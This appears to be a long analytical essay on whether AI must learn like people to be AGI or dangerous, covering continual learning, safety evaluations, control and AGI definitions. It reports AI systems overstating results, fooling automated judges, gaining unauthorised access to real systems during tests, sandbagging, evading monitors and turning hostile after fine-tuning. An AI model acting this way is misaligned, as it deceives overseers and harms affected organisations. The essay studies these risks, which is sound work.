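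The results do fit the first half of Patel's prediction well, because they are extremely impressive and have little immediate use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications, but he expects some eventually, once people or AI systems have understood the papers' "clever new ideas" and applied them elsewhere.

### Can a poor learner invent a better one?

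If AI can discover new mathematics without learning as people do, perhaps it can also discover how to make AI learn as people do. Poor learning would then delay AI only until automated researchers fixed it. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible". Researchers had been working on the problem for most of a century, and he didn't see how an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve it. He also argued that a company trying to automate its best researchers had no need to train models to make PowerPoint slides.

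By November 2026 Patel had largely changed his mind about automated research, with good reason. An inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Evolution produced human learning by trial and error, without any understanding. Decades of human failure are also less discouraging than they used to be, since Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859.

However, a low success rate is less of a problem in mathematics than in most fields. OpenAI's model made no substantial progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but this did little harm because people and software can check which proofs are correct. In AI research, people have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. These can take a lot of time and computing power, so a low success rate wastes much more of both.

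The usual reply to Patel is that AI research still needs less learning on the job than most work. Models are trained on the published literature, the work is mostly code and text, and many experiments give a numerical result within hours or days. An AI company can also retrain its models on its own researchers' work, but would need a hospital's permission to use Maria's work. Todd expects that AI could automate AI research before most other jobs.

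Epoch AI tested something close to the necessary skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

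This is evidence that automated researchers were not yet good at improving how AI learns. But it involved only one method, and the failures don't clearly come from poor learning. A model that overstates its results may be discarding useful evidence because it judges its own work badly. People could correct for that, at least while they still supervise the research.

Reed objects more generally that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for models to practise on. There are plenty of books about negotiation, for example, but few complete records of what negotiators did at each step. Training on the books is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says better sample efficiency wouldn't help if there is no relevant data. Simulation wouldn't help much either, because some of the information doesn't exist until real customers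 choose one product over another.

Maria had no data about her hospital before she started there either. She was useful because she could learn once she arrived, so an AI that learned as well as she did could also start without local data. Reed anticipates this reply, but he doubts that researchers working inside a data centre could develop such a learner, because they would need a wide variety of real problems to tell which learning method was best. Without those problems, they would end up improving scores on tests that had stopped measuring anything useful because they had become targets, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

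The Center for AI Safety ran into a version of this problem with the automated judge it built for the Remote Labor Index. It had adjusted the judge to match human judgements of older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which is the kind of task that is difficult for AI agents.

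An automated researcher relying on this judge would have thought GPT-5.5 was almost three times as good as it was. But the judge put the models in nearly the right order. That may be enough to choose the better of two training methods, at least until repeated selection starts to favour models that fool the judge.

Reed's argument is strongest against an AI that improves itself in complete isolation. But AI companies have millions of outside customers, and their own engineers use the models all day. Cursor already uses its users' reactions to retrain a model every few hours.

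Any delay would depend partly on how much real-world experience AI systems need. Patel suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't. If he is right, a company might need to place AI in a few thousand workplaces of each kind, rather than throughout the economy. That would still slow AI down, but perhaps by less than Reed expects.

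### Where poor learning still predicts failure

AI's lack of human-like learning has poorly predicted failure on work that a capable newcomer could do from the available files. Programming is the clearest example, even at very large companies with their own practices. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout Stripe's 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. A new programmer would need a long time to learn that much code, but most of the information the model needed was written down, and it could run the code to check whether the change worked.

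Models do worse when the knowledge they need is in people's heads and the results take weeks to appear. At the beginning of 2026, Todd's examples of what AI did worse than almost all humans included managing work that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. METR's 27-hour tasks are longer than that in working time, but they have checkable answers and don't involve waiting for other people. Patel's video editing is similar to the bathroom job, because he may not be able to say what he likes until he sees it, and viewers' reactions come even later.

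Some of Epoch AI's results fit this pattern. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, but no model reached employee level on any task. A contractor works mainly from instructions, while an employee also knows from experience what colleagues will question and which details have caused trouble before.

Other failures in the same test may have little to do with a lack of experience at Epoch AI. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A new employee with good judgement would avoid many of these mistakes in her first week. If a copy of the model given months of editors' corrections still made them as often as a fresh copy, that would be good evidence that inexperience has little to do with them.

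## Would AI become dangerous before or after it learns as people do?

AI still does worst at work that depends on months of experience in one place. If causing serious harm also required such experience, people could reasonably expect little danger until AI learned as they do.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, thinks that asking when AGI will arrive hides the danger of systems with very uneven abilities. He noted that language models could do PhD-level science exams and still lose repeatedly at tic-tac-toe without working out what to do about it. He expected AI to stay this uneven in the near future, and argued that such a system could become very powerful in some domains while staying far below people in others. He wasn't assuming that AGI was close, as he had asked people why they expected it soon and found their arguments weak.

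Another commenter replied that what matters is whether a system's combined abilities let it handle about as many kinds of problems as a person can. Sotala agreed that such a system would be an existential risk, but he thought a much narrower one could also be a serious risk.

Steven Byrnes, who thinks language models will never learn as people do, partly agrees. In an interview, he told Liron, the host of Doom Debates, that the limits of language models are a separate question from whether they could wipe out humanity, and he encouraged people worried about extinction to work on it. He thinks language models couldn't kill everyone and then run the world by themselves, which he finds a little reassuring, but a catastrophe doesn't require anyone to run the world afterwards.

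### Hacking, weapons and AI research

How much learning a harmful act requires depends largely on how long the act takes and whether its target keeps changing. Someone breaking into a computer network has to learn how the network works, but this may take only hours, and each attempt gives immediate feedback. Current models can do that kind of learning in their context windows.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

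The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. The incidents are good evidence that models with frozen weights can break into real systems, but weaker evidence about what the models were trying to do, especially where they were told that nothing was real.

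Other companies have had incidents too. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses patterns across the industry and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Biological misuse may require even less learning from the AI, because the person misusing it can do the learning. If an experiment fails, the person can remember why and tell a fresh copy of the model a month later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how dangerous its products were.

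The safeguards against this have not been perfect either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests.

Automated AI research probably requires more learning on the job than hacking does, but it has advanced quickly without such learning. In a February 2026 report, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. By August, the best tests of this ability no longer distinguished between strong models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's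 early-warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

Company safety frameworks take much the same approach as Sotala. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its thresholds concern whether a model can automate AI research or help develop new biological and chemical weapons. A system could reach either threshold without being AGI under any definition in common use.

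These thresholds avoid arguments about the word "AGI", but people can still argue about whether a model has crossed them. Companies can also move them, and Anthropic changed both between February and August. Even good thresholds are of limited use if nobody has to act when a model crosses them. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, complains that the latest version of Anthropic's framework drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

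### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

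The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

Poor learning is probably one of the limits that keep the risk low. Suppose a model tried to gain control of a company's computers over six months. It would have to remember which employees had become suspicious, what the security team had changed, and which of its earlier attempts had failed. A model with frozen weights would need to keep this in notes, which would make the plan harder to carry out and easier for people to discover.

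Other plans wouldn't need memory. Anthropic's report separately covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Thousands of copies could weaken safety research this way without communicating, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices.

Human-like learning would remove one source of protection, but other improvements could also remove protection. A model that was much better at hiding its reasoning, or at finding weaknesses in monitoring software, could be more dangerous even if it still forgot everything between sessions.

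### When users no longer have the model that passed the tests

Safety testing relies heavily on frozen weights. A developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so people use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that if the weights kept changing, the test results might be accurate on the day of release, but each update would take the model further from the one the developer tested.

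Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, made the same point at Davos in January 2026. She said that machine learning students are taught early that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", and that models that learn after release mix the two. Transformer quotes her warning that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

This can happen without anyone attacking the model. Suppose Maria's hospital uses an assistant that won't order controlled drugs without a pharmacist's signature, and the assistant learns from whether staff are satisfied. Staff sometimes say the pharmacist has already agreed by phone, and this is true 98 times out of 100. The assistant can please more people by giving in, but once it learns to do so, it no longer prevents the other two orders, which are the reason for the rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a similar example, in which users of a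 programming assistant insist that they are security professionals.

A model could also learn dangerous skills from legitimate users, such as security researchers discussing how to exploit a flaw. Or it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. Its test results would then stay good while its ordinary behaviour got worse.

Safety training has no special protection from these effects, because the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests are mixed up with those that make it useful, and learning changes both. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche adds that a model might keep its rule against deception but gradually change what it counts as deception. It might then no longer apply the rule to a request that it used to refuse.

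The obvious remedy is to test the model again after every update, but this gets harder as updates become more frequent. Cursor's five-hour cycle for retraining Composer would allow about 1,750 updates a year. If each had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be

*1 − 0.999^1750 ≈ 83%*

With four releases a year and the same risk each time, the yearly risk would be about 0.4%. The comparison overstates the risk of small updates, because each is probably much less risky than a whole new model, and a developer can reverse it within hours of noticing a fault. But each small update would have to be over 400 times less risky for the yearly totals to be equal.

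Retesting also gives the model practice. If it learns from everything it encounters, it may learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), originally a conference talk, argues that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Updating the weights separately for each customer would multiply the work of testing and alignment. If 500 companies each had their own model and updated it every minute, there would be 720,000 new versions a day.

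Keeping what a model learns in notes would help but not completely solve the problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a June 2026 essay, points out that a model's notes may eventually contain months of experience, with later entries depending on earlier ones. Before release, testers could invent notes of the same length, but giving them a realistic history would be much harder.

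| What changes after release | Can people read it? | What the original tests still tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | As much as they did at release |
| Notes in ordinary language | Yes, though there may be a lot to read | A good deal, if testers also check the notes |
| Weights, within a set distance of the tested model | Mostly not | Something, depending on the limit |
| Weights, without a limit | Mostly not | Less and less |

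The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can change from the tested version before it is automatically retested. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. None of these proposals is fully developed. A useful limit would also require a measure of change that reflects danger, since a small change to the weights might be more dangerous than a large one.

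Researchers could also look inside the model. If they knew which internal features made it refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and might find a problem before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features rely on the network staying the same, and researchers don't yet have good ways to track features as the network learns.

### How goals could change at work

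A developer can choose training material that encourages honesty and remove exercises that reward cheating, but it has much less control over what a model learns in thousands of workplaces. The June 2026 essay compares this to how jobs change people. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulating others. The essay's closest example from AI research is an agent that researchers trained to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. In a real product, Cursor's training accidentally encouraged Composer to issue invalid commands.

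A model's goals could also change because it thinks about them. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes conflict, and a model trained to have all three might respond by ranking one above the others. Or it might replace its many values with one simple principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians. At present, a model usually loses such a conclusion when the session ends. A model that could remember it would act on it again and might build on it.

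This reflection may never extend to the model's most basic goals, since a model can think hard about how to carry out an instruction without asking whether to obey it. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view. However, developers may encourage models to reflect on their basic goals. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

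Goals could then spread between copies through shared notes or weight updates. Alex Mallen argues that this would favour a dangerous kind of goal, the desire for lasting influence, because a copy that cares only about finishing today's work has no reason to influence later copies. Even if very few copies wanted lasting influence, they would be the ones trying to pass that goal on. Chatbots have already persuaded users to post text online that makes other chatbots adopt the same persona, though this depends on people to do the copying.

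Continual learning could also make AI safer in some ways. If a model kept readable notes, monitors could see what it had learned over months as well as its reasoning in one session. Developers could quickly train away bad habits they found, and a model that remembered its past actions could give a better account of them, if it was honest. One reader of the essay added that what a model chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says.

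### Experiments with further training

A modest amount of further training can change a model's character in surprising ways. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The original model almost never did this.

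In a comparison run, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model wrote similar code but didn't become hostile, so the code itself didn't cause the hostility. The model seems to have learned from the first set of examples that it was the sort of assistant that harms people without telling them.

In a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans describes a later experiment that is more worrying for anyone who hopes to filter what a model learns. His team trained a model on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him. No single fact would have alarmed an auditor, and even a very thorough check of the data would probably have found nothing wrong.

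Saved notes can also make an AI less safe. Shuai Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a coding agent refused nearly all harmful requests at first, but only a little over half once it could draw on memories of its earlier tasks, even though its weights hadn't changed.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a real job. Betley and Evans used narrow sets of examples designed to teach one thing, while an assistant at a hospital would learn from thousands of ordinary orders and conversations. That variety might weaken the effect of a bad lesson. The models were also older, and developers have since learned more about the problem. The experiments are good evidence that safety training can fail without anyone attacking it, but they don't measure how often that would happen in normal use.

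The June 2026 essay expresses cautious optimism that developers could counteract drift with a little training in good character every day, before each new version goes to users. An experiment could test this by running two copies of a model in the same simulated job for six months, giving only one the daily training, and repeating the original safety tests on both each week.

### What one copy learns, all could know

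In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that AI able to learn on the job could become far more capable than any person, even without better algorithms. Human workers can pass on only part of what they learn, but copies of an AI might combine everything they learn. Because each copy would do a different job, the model as a whole would be learning nearly every job in the economy.

If a company ran 100,000 copies of an AI for a year, they would accumulate 100,000 years of experience, as much as 2,500 people do in 40-year careers. Much of it would be repetitive, and Patel himself later suggested that the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others hadn't. But even the useful part would be more than any individual could acquire.

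Combining that experience may be hard. Notes are easy to share, but 100,000 sets of notes wouldn't fit in a context window. Merging many separate changes to the weights could erase old skills, which already happens when developers repeatedly update a model for a single business. Many customers, including hospitals, would refuse to let a supplier share what its model learned from them. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that learning efficiently from each experience might take so much computing power that the change would be slower than Patel expected.

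Sharing what each copy learns could make AI safer or more dangerous. If one copy learned how to get past a monitor, every copy might know how by the next day. A correction could spread just as fast if someone noticed the problem.

This weakens human-like learning as a marker of danger, even for people who think learning matters most. Maria learns from one job at a time. A model that needed ten times as much experience as she does to learn each lesson would fail a test of human-like learning, but with 100,000 copies it could still learn far more than she ever will.

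### Would a human-like learner be ruthless?

Byrnes gives a different reason to expect danger after AI learns as people do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, with no concern for whether people lived or died.

Byrnes starts by asking how an AI could found a company or invent a new science. Random actions would almost never succeed, so the AI needs a way to find the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has goals and searches for actions that achieve them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do.

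He argues that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation. The people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, so neither are the models. A program that searches for outcomes, by contrast, will use any method that scores well. If its goal is for people to be happy, it may drug them by force. If it loses points for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Programmers who worked with such systems before language models became popular saw many examples of this in games and simulations.

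People also learn from reward, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to innate social instincts. He is trying to work out how these instincts function so that developers can build something like them, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

Byrnes then considers whether developers could avoid the problem by using only language models. He imagines millions of them in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry over such a period without anyone supplying training data, but Byrnes thinks today's language models couldn't. Models modified to do so would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of what works would prevent errors from piling up. Over the centuries, what the models learned from that test would gradually replace what they had learned from human writing. On this view, AI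 that learns without limit is ruthless by default, even if it began as a language model.

The best reply is that a model could use the values it already has to judge what it learns, as people often do. A nurse who wants to help her patients may become very good at persuading them to take their medicine, but she would probably stop if she caught herself frightening them into it. Her values set her goal and also limit how she pursues it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a model with a good character could do the same, and that developers could keep training that character as the model learned.

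Byrnes answered that character training works because a model has learned from human text what words such as "honest" mean. If everyone on the internet who promised to be honest then lied, training a model to call itself honest would make it lie. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason we have to expect such training to work. Developers could instead have a fixed second model judge the learner's behaviour. But strong training against a fixed judge teaches the learner to fool it, and weak training may not correct a learner that has already changed a lot.

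Another commenter asked about people whose memories lasted only an hour but who could read and write. They might still invent a great deal by taking careful notes, and their social instincts would affect how they used them. If a language model has absorbed something like these instincts by imitation, it might also make discoveries without becoming ruthless. Byrnes doubts that language models can imitate how people learn entirely new subjects, so he doesn't think such a model would discover much.

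Byrnes's argument gives a clear reason why the ability to learn from reward wouldn't automatically make an AI kind, but it doesn't show that developers will fail to add kindness. Byrnes is pessimistic about their chances, and told Liron that he puts the probability of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at about 90%.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with his claim in February that models which got their power mainly from imitation could never go far beyond what people had written. AI models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. He could reply that these proofs mostly recombine known methods and so are consistent with imitation. Otherwise, either imitation can take a model further than he thought, or training by reward now contributes much more than it did. By his own reasoning, a larger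 contribution from reward training would be a reason to worry about models that don't yet learn as people do.

### Two ways of being wrong

People who treat human-like learning as the sign of danger may act too late. Suppose AI takes over most AI research in 2027 but doesn't learn as people do until 2030. A government waiting for human-like learning would respond to the automation of AI research three years late. It would also be unprepared for any serious AI-enabled hacking or biological attack before 2030, since those may require even less learning.

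People who ignore learning could miss a different warning. Suppose a company tests a model with fixed weights, finds it below every capability threshold, and a year later lets the weights change as the model works. The model's scores in hacking and biology would be the same on that day as before, so no threshold would require new precautions. But the company's evidence that the model was safe would start to go out of date, and copies of the model could begin to share what they learned.

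Assuming that AI will be safe until it learns as people do looks more dangerous at present than overlooking the risks such learning could add. Models with frozen weights have already entered real computer systems, and METR thinks they may have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The second mistake is easier to avoid, because a company can watch for dangerous capabilities and also run new tests when a model starts learning after release. Patel emphasizes learning and gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, but he wrote in the same essay that preparing for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 still made a lot of sense.

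*Real AGI* predicts that each ability added to a language model, such as better memory or more autonomy, will make it more useful and more dangerous. The usefulness of these abilities gives developers a strong incentive to keep adding them. On that view, poor learning makes models safer only temporarily, because many companies are working to improve it.

### Would early versions give notice?

If companies release AI systems that learn poorly before ones that learn well, as Patel expects, people should get plenty of warning before continual learning is fully solved. Composer's bad behavior was a small warning of this kind, and Cursor corrected it while the harm was minor.

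Whether this continues depends partly on how much learning is enough to be dangerous. A reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observed that nobody knows how much learning would break the assumptions behind current safety methods. If a little is enough, even clumsy learning could be dangerous, as well as being a warning.

Early versions may also become good very quickly. A commenter on *Real AGI* argued that it is risky to plan on getting close to such a system and stopping short of danger, because the system would help its developers go the rest of the way. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly expects automated research to bring years of ordinary progress in learning within months. People might therefore have only a few months to respond to a warning.

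The public might not see the early versions. According to the June 2026 essay, companies would plausibly keep their most capable learners in-house to work on hard research, and sell only frozen snapshots that had passed safety tests. Selling snapshots would protect customers from a model that changed in unexpected ways. But outsiders would then know least about the riskiest systems, unless a competitor released a version that anyone could download.

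Outside evaluators could narrow that gap if companies let them in, but METR's November work at Anthropic suggests that the public might see their conclusions without much of the key evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. A company with a working method for continual learning would have the same reason to keep the details secret, because the method would be very valuable to competitors.

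## How do other definitions and thresholds compare?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and welcomed people to "the AGI era". Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither man gave a definition. The release created a natural experiment because people with very different definitions of AGI had to judge the same model in the same week.

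Both companies stood to gain from the claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The announcement was also Huang's second of its kind that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. These are reasons to look for independent evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

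### What GPT-6 Astra passed and failed

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, none of which is generally accepted. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but between 41% and 60% on three tests of work by AI agents.

Astra came closest to meeting a learning-based definition. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Chollet, who had earlier estimated 2030 for AGI, said it might arrive sooner. But ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI.

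Astra probably did not meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Little direct evidence was available in September, because OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). But when Epoch AI later tried GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work, the model did not meet the standard for employees on any task.

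The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks and count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them, and that he would like to see Astra try. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The tasks may well be too hard for a definition of AGI, but Marcus and Brundage chose them in 2024, before that definition or Astra existed.

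Nobody could judge Astra on some of the older tests. The AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Another test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, would require a robot.

It also matters which system a claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", so it might count the combined abilities of several models, but most other definitions require one system to have all the abilities.

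Learning was only part of the dispute. Brockman emphasised how fast Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the same publication that he expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra couldn't. Marcus doubted it would be reliable in open-ended work. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach's complaint was partly about learning, though, because he thought such models had to read far too much.

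People who define AGI by learning could have taken either side. Astra is good evidence for AGI if learning means mastering an unfamiliar game efficiently. If learning means getting better at a job over six months, there was almost no evidence either way.

### Levels instead of a finish line

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI on two scales, performance and generality. The performance levels are emerging, competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (top 10%), virtuoso (top 1%) and superhuman. Generality is whether a system performs at a given level in one narrow area or across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. A pocket calculator is superhuman in one narrow area. The chatbots of 2023 were general, but only at the emerging level.

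According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), most people's idea of AGI roughly matches the competent level. The framework rates autonomy separately, because how much a system does alone is partly the user's choice.

The levels explain some of the September dispute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, was talking about generality, while Walsh was talking about performance. But as Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI*, the framework doesn't specify which tasks count or how to sample them. A system that was expert at nearly everything but forgot each day's work might rate as expert if learning was one task in a hundred, and much lower if it was one in five.

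### Jobs and profits

Several other definitions are similar to OpenAI's but more precise. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer tries it in a job and then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and his threshold for it is AI that can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

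Weighting by wages makes a large difference. Suppose an economy has ten cleaners earning $30,000 each and five accountants earning $100,000 each. The accountants are a third of the workers but earn $500,000 of the $800,000 in wages, or 62.5%. An AI that could replace the accountants but not the cleaners would therefore meet Mann's threshold.

Todd's stricter test is whether an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. In early 2026, he thought AI clearly hadn't passed it. Leaked documents reportedly show that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to count, but they depend on prices, competitors and the cost of chips as well as on what the AI can do.

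Economic definitions measure something the public cares about. But an employer may replace a worker with an AI because it is cheap, even if it does the job less well. AI may also meet the stricter definitions too late for them to be of much use. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* makes this objection to high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

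### Automated research and dangerous capabilities

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures group, have replaced AGI with the automation of AI research.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for forecasts. It estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. If automated research fit two years of algorithmic progress into one, the gain from algorithms would be 3 × 3, or 9, and the total would be 1.5 × 2.5 × 9, or about 34. The total might be lower in practice, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

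A forecaster can look for such a speed-up without deciding whether the AI behind it is AGI. Genewein and colleagues think tracking the automation of research could be very useful for forecasting. They also think AI may bring a series of large changes rather than a single change when AGI arrives.

Safety frameworks mostly use narrower thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

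### Could AI carry on without people?

Ajeya Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone on Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026. The milestone is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

Cotra wants to know whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, since nobody would be left to repair the power grid. Her milestone depends on both what AI can do and how widely people have deployed it. She considers this an advantage. She expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who expects otherwise has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

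She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought today's AI clearly couldn't form one, and listed learning on the job and flexible memory among the things it lacked. Her definition doesn't mention learning, but AI systems that had to find new materials and invent new technology for centuries would have to learn a great deal.

She also gives reasons not to wait for this milestone. AI might take over while it still depended on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. There would probably be a period when a few people still worked in the supply chain and nobody knew whether AI could manage without them.

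### Five criteria for settling a claim

Aguilera Briones rates how well each definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived, scoring it low, partial or high on five criteria.

- **Testability:** Would competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Generality:** Does a system need to do well across areas fixed in advance, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** Is it clear whether the system has to set its own goals?
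- **Standard of comparison:** Which people, or what else, does the system have to match?
- **Stability:** Do results stay comparable over time?

A separate audit, which gives no total score, records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict on whether a system meets it, who certifies that verdict, whether anyone can appeal it, and who may change the rules.

Aguilera Briones scored the definitions on five criteria. Chollet's definition gets high marks for testability, generality and its standard of comparison, and partial marks for the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework gets the same marks, while OpenAI's definition gets partial marks on all five. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so it isn't clear that others would agree.

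These ratings apply to Chollet's definition, tested with the ARC-AGI puzzles. A definition that also required social modelling and lifelong accumulation of knowledge would rate lower because it would be only partly testable. No existing benchmark tests a system over six months in one job.

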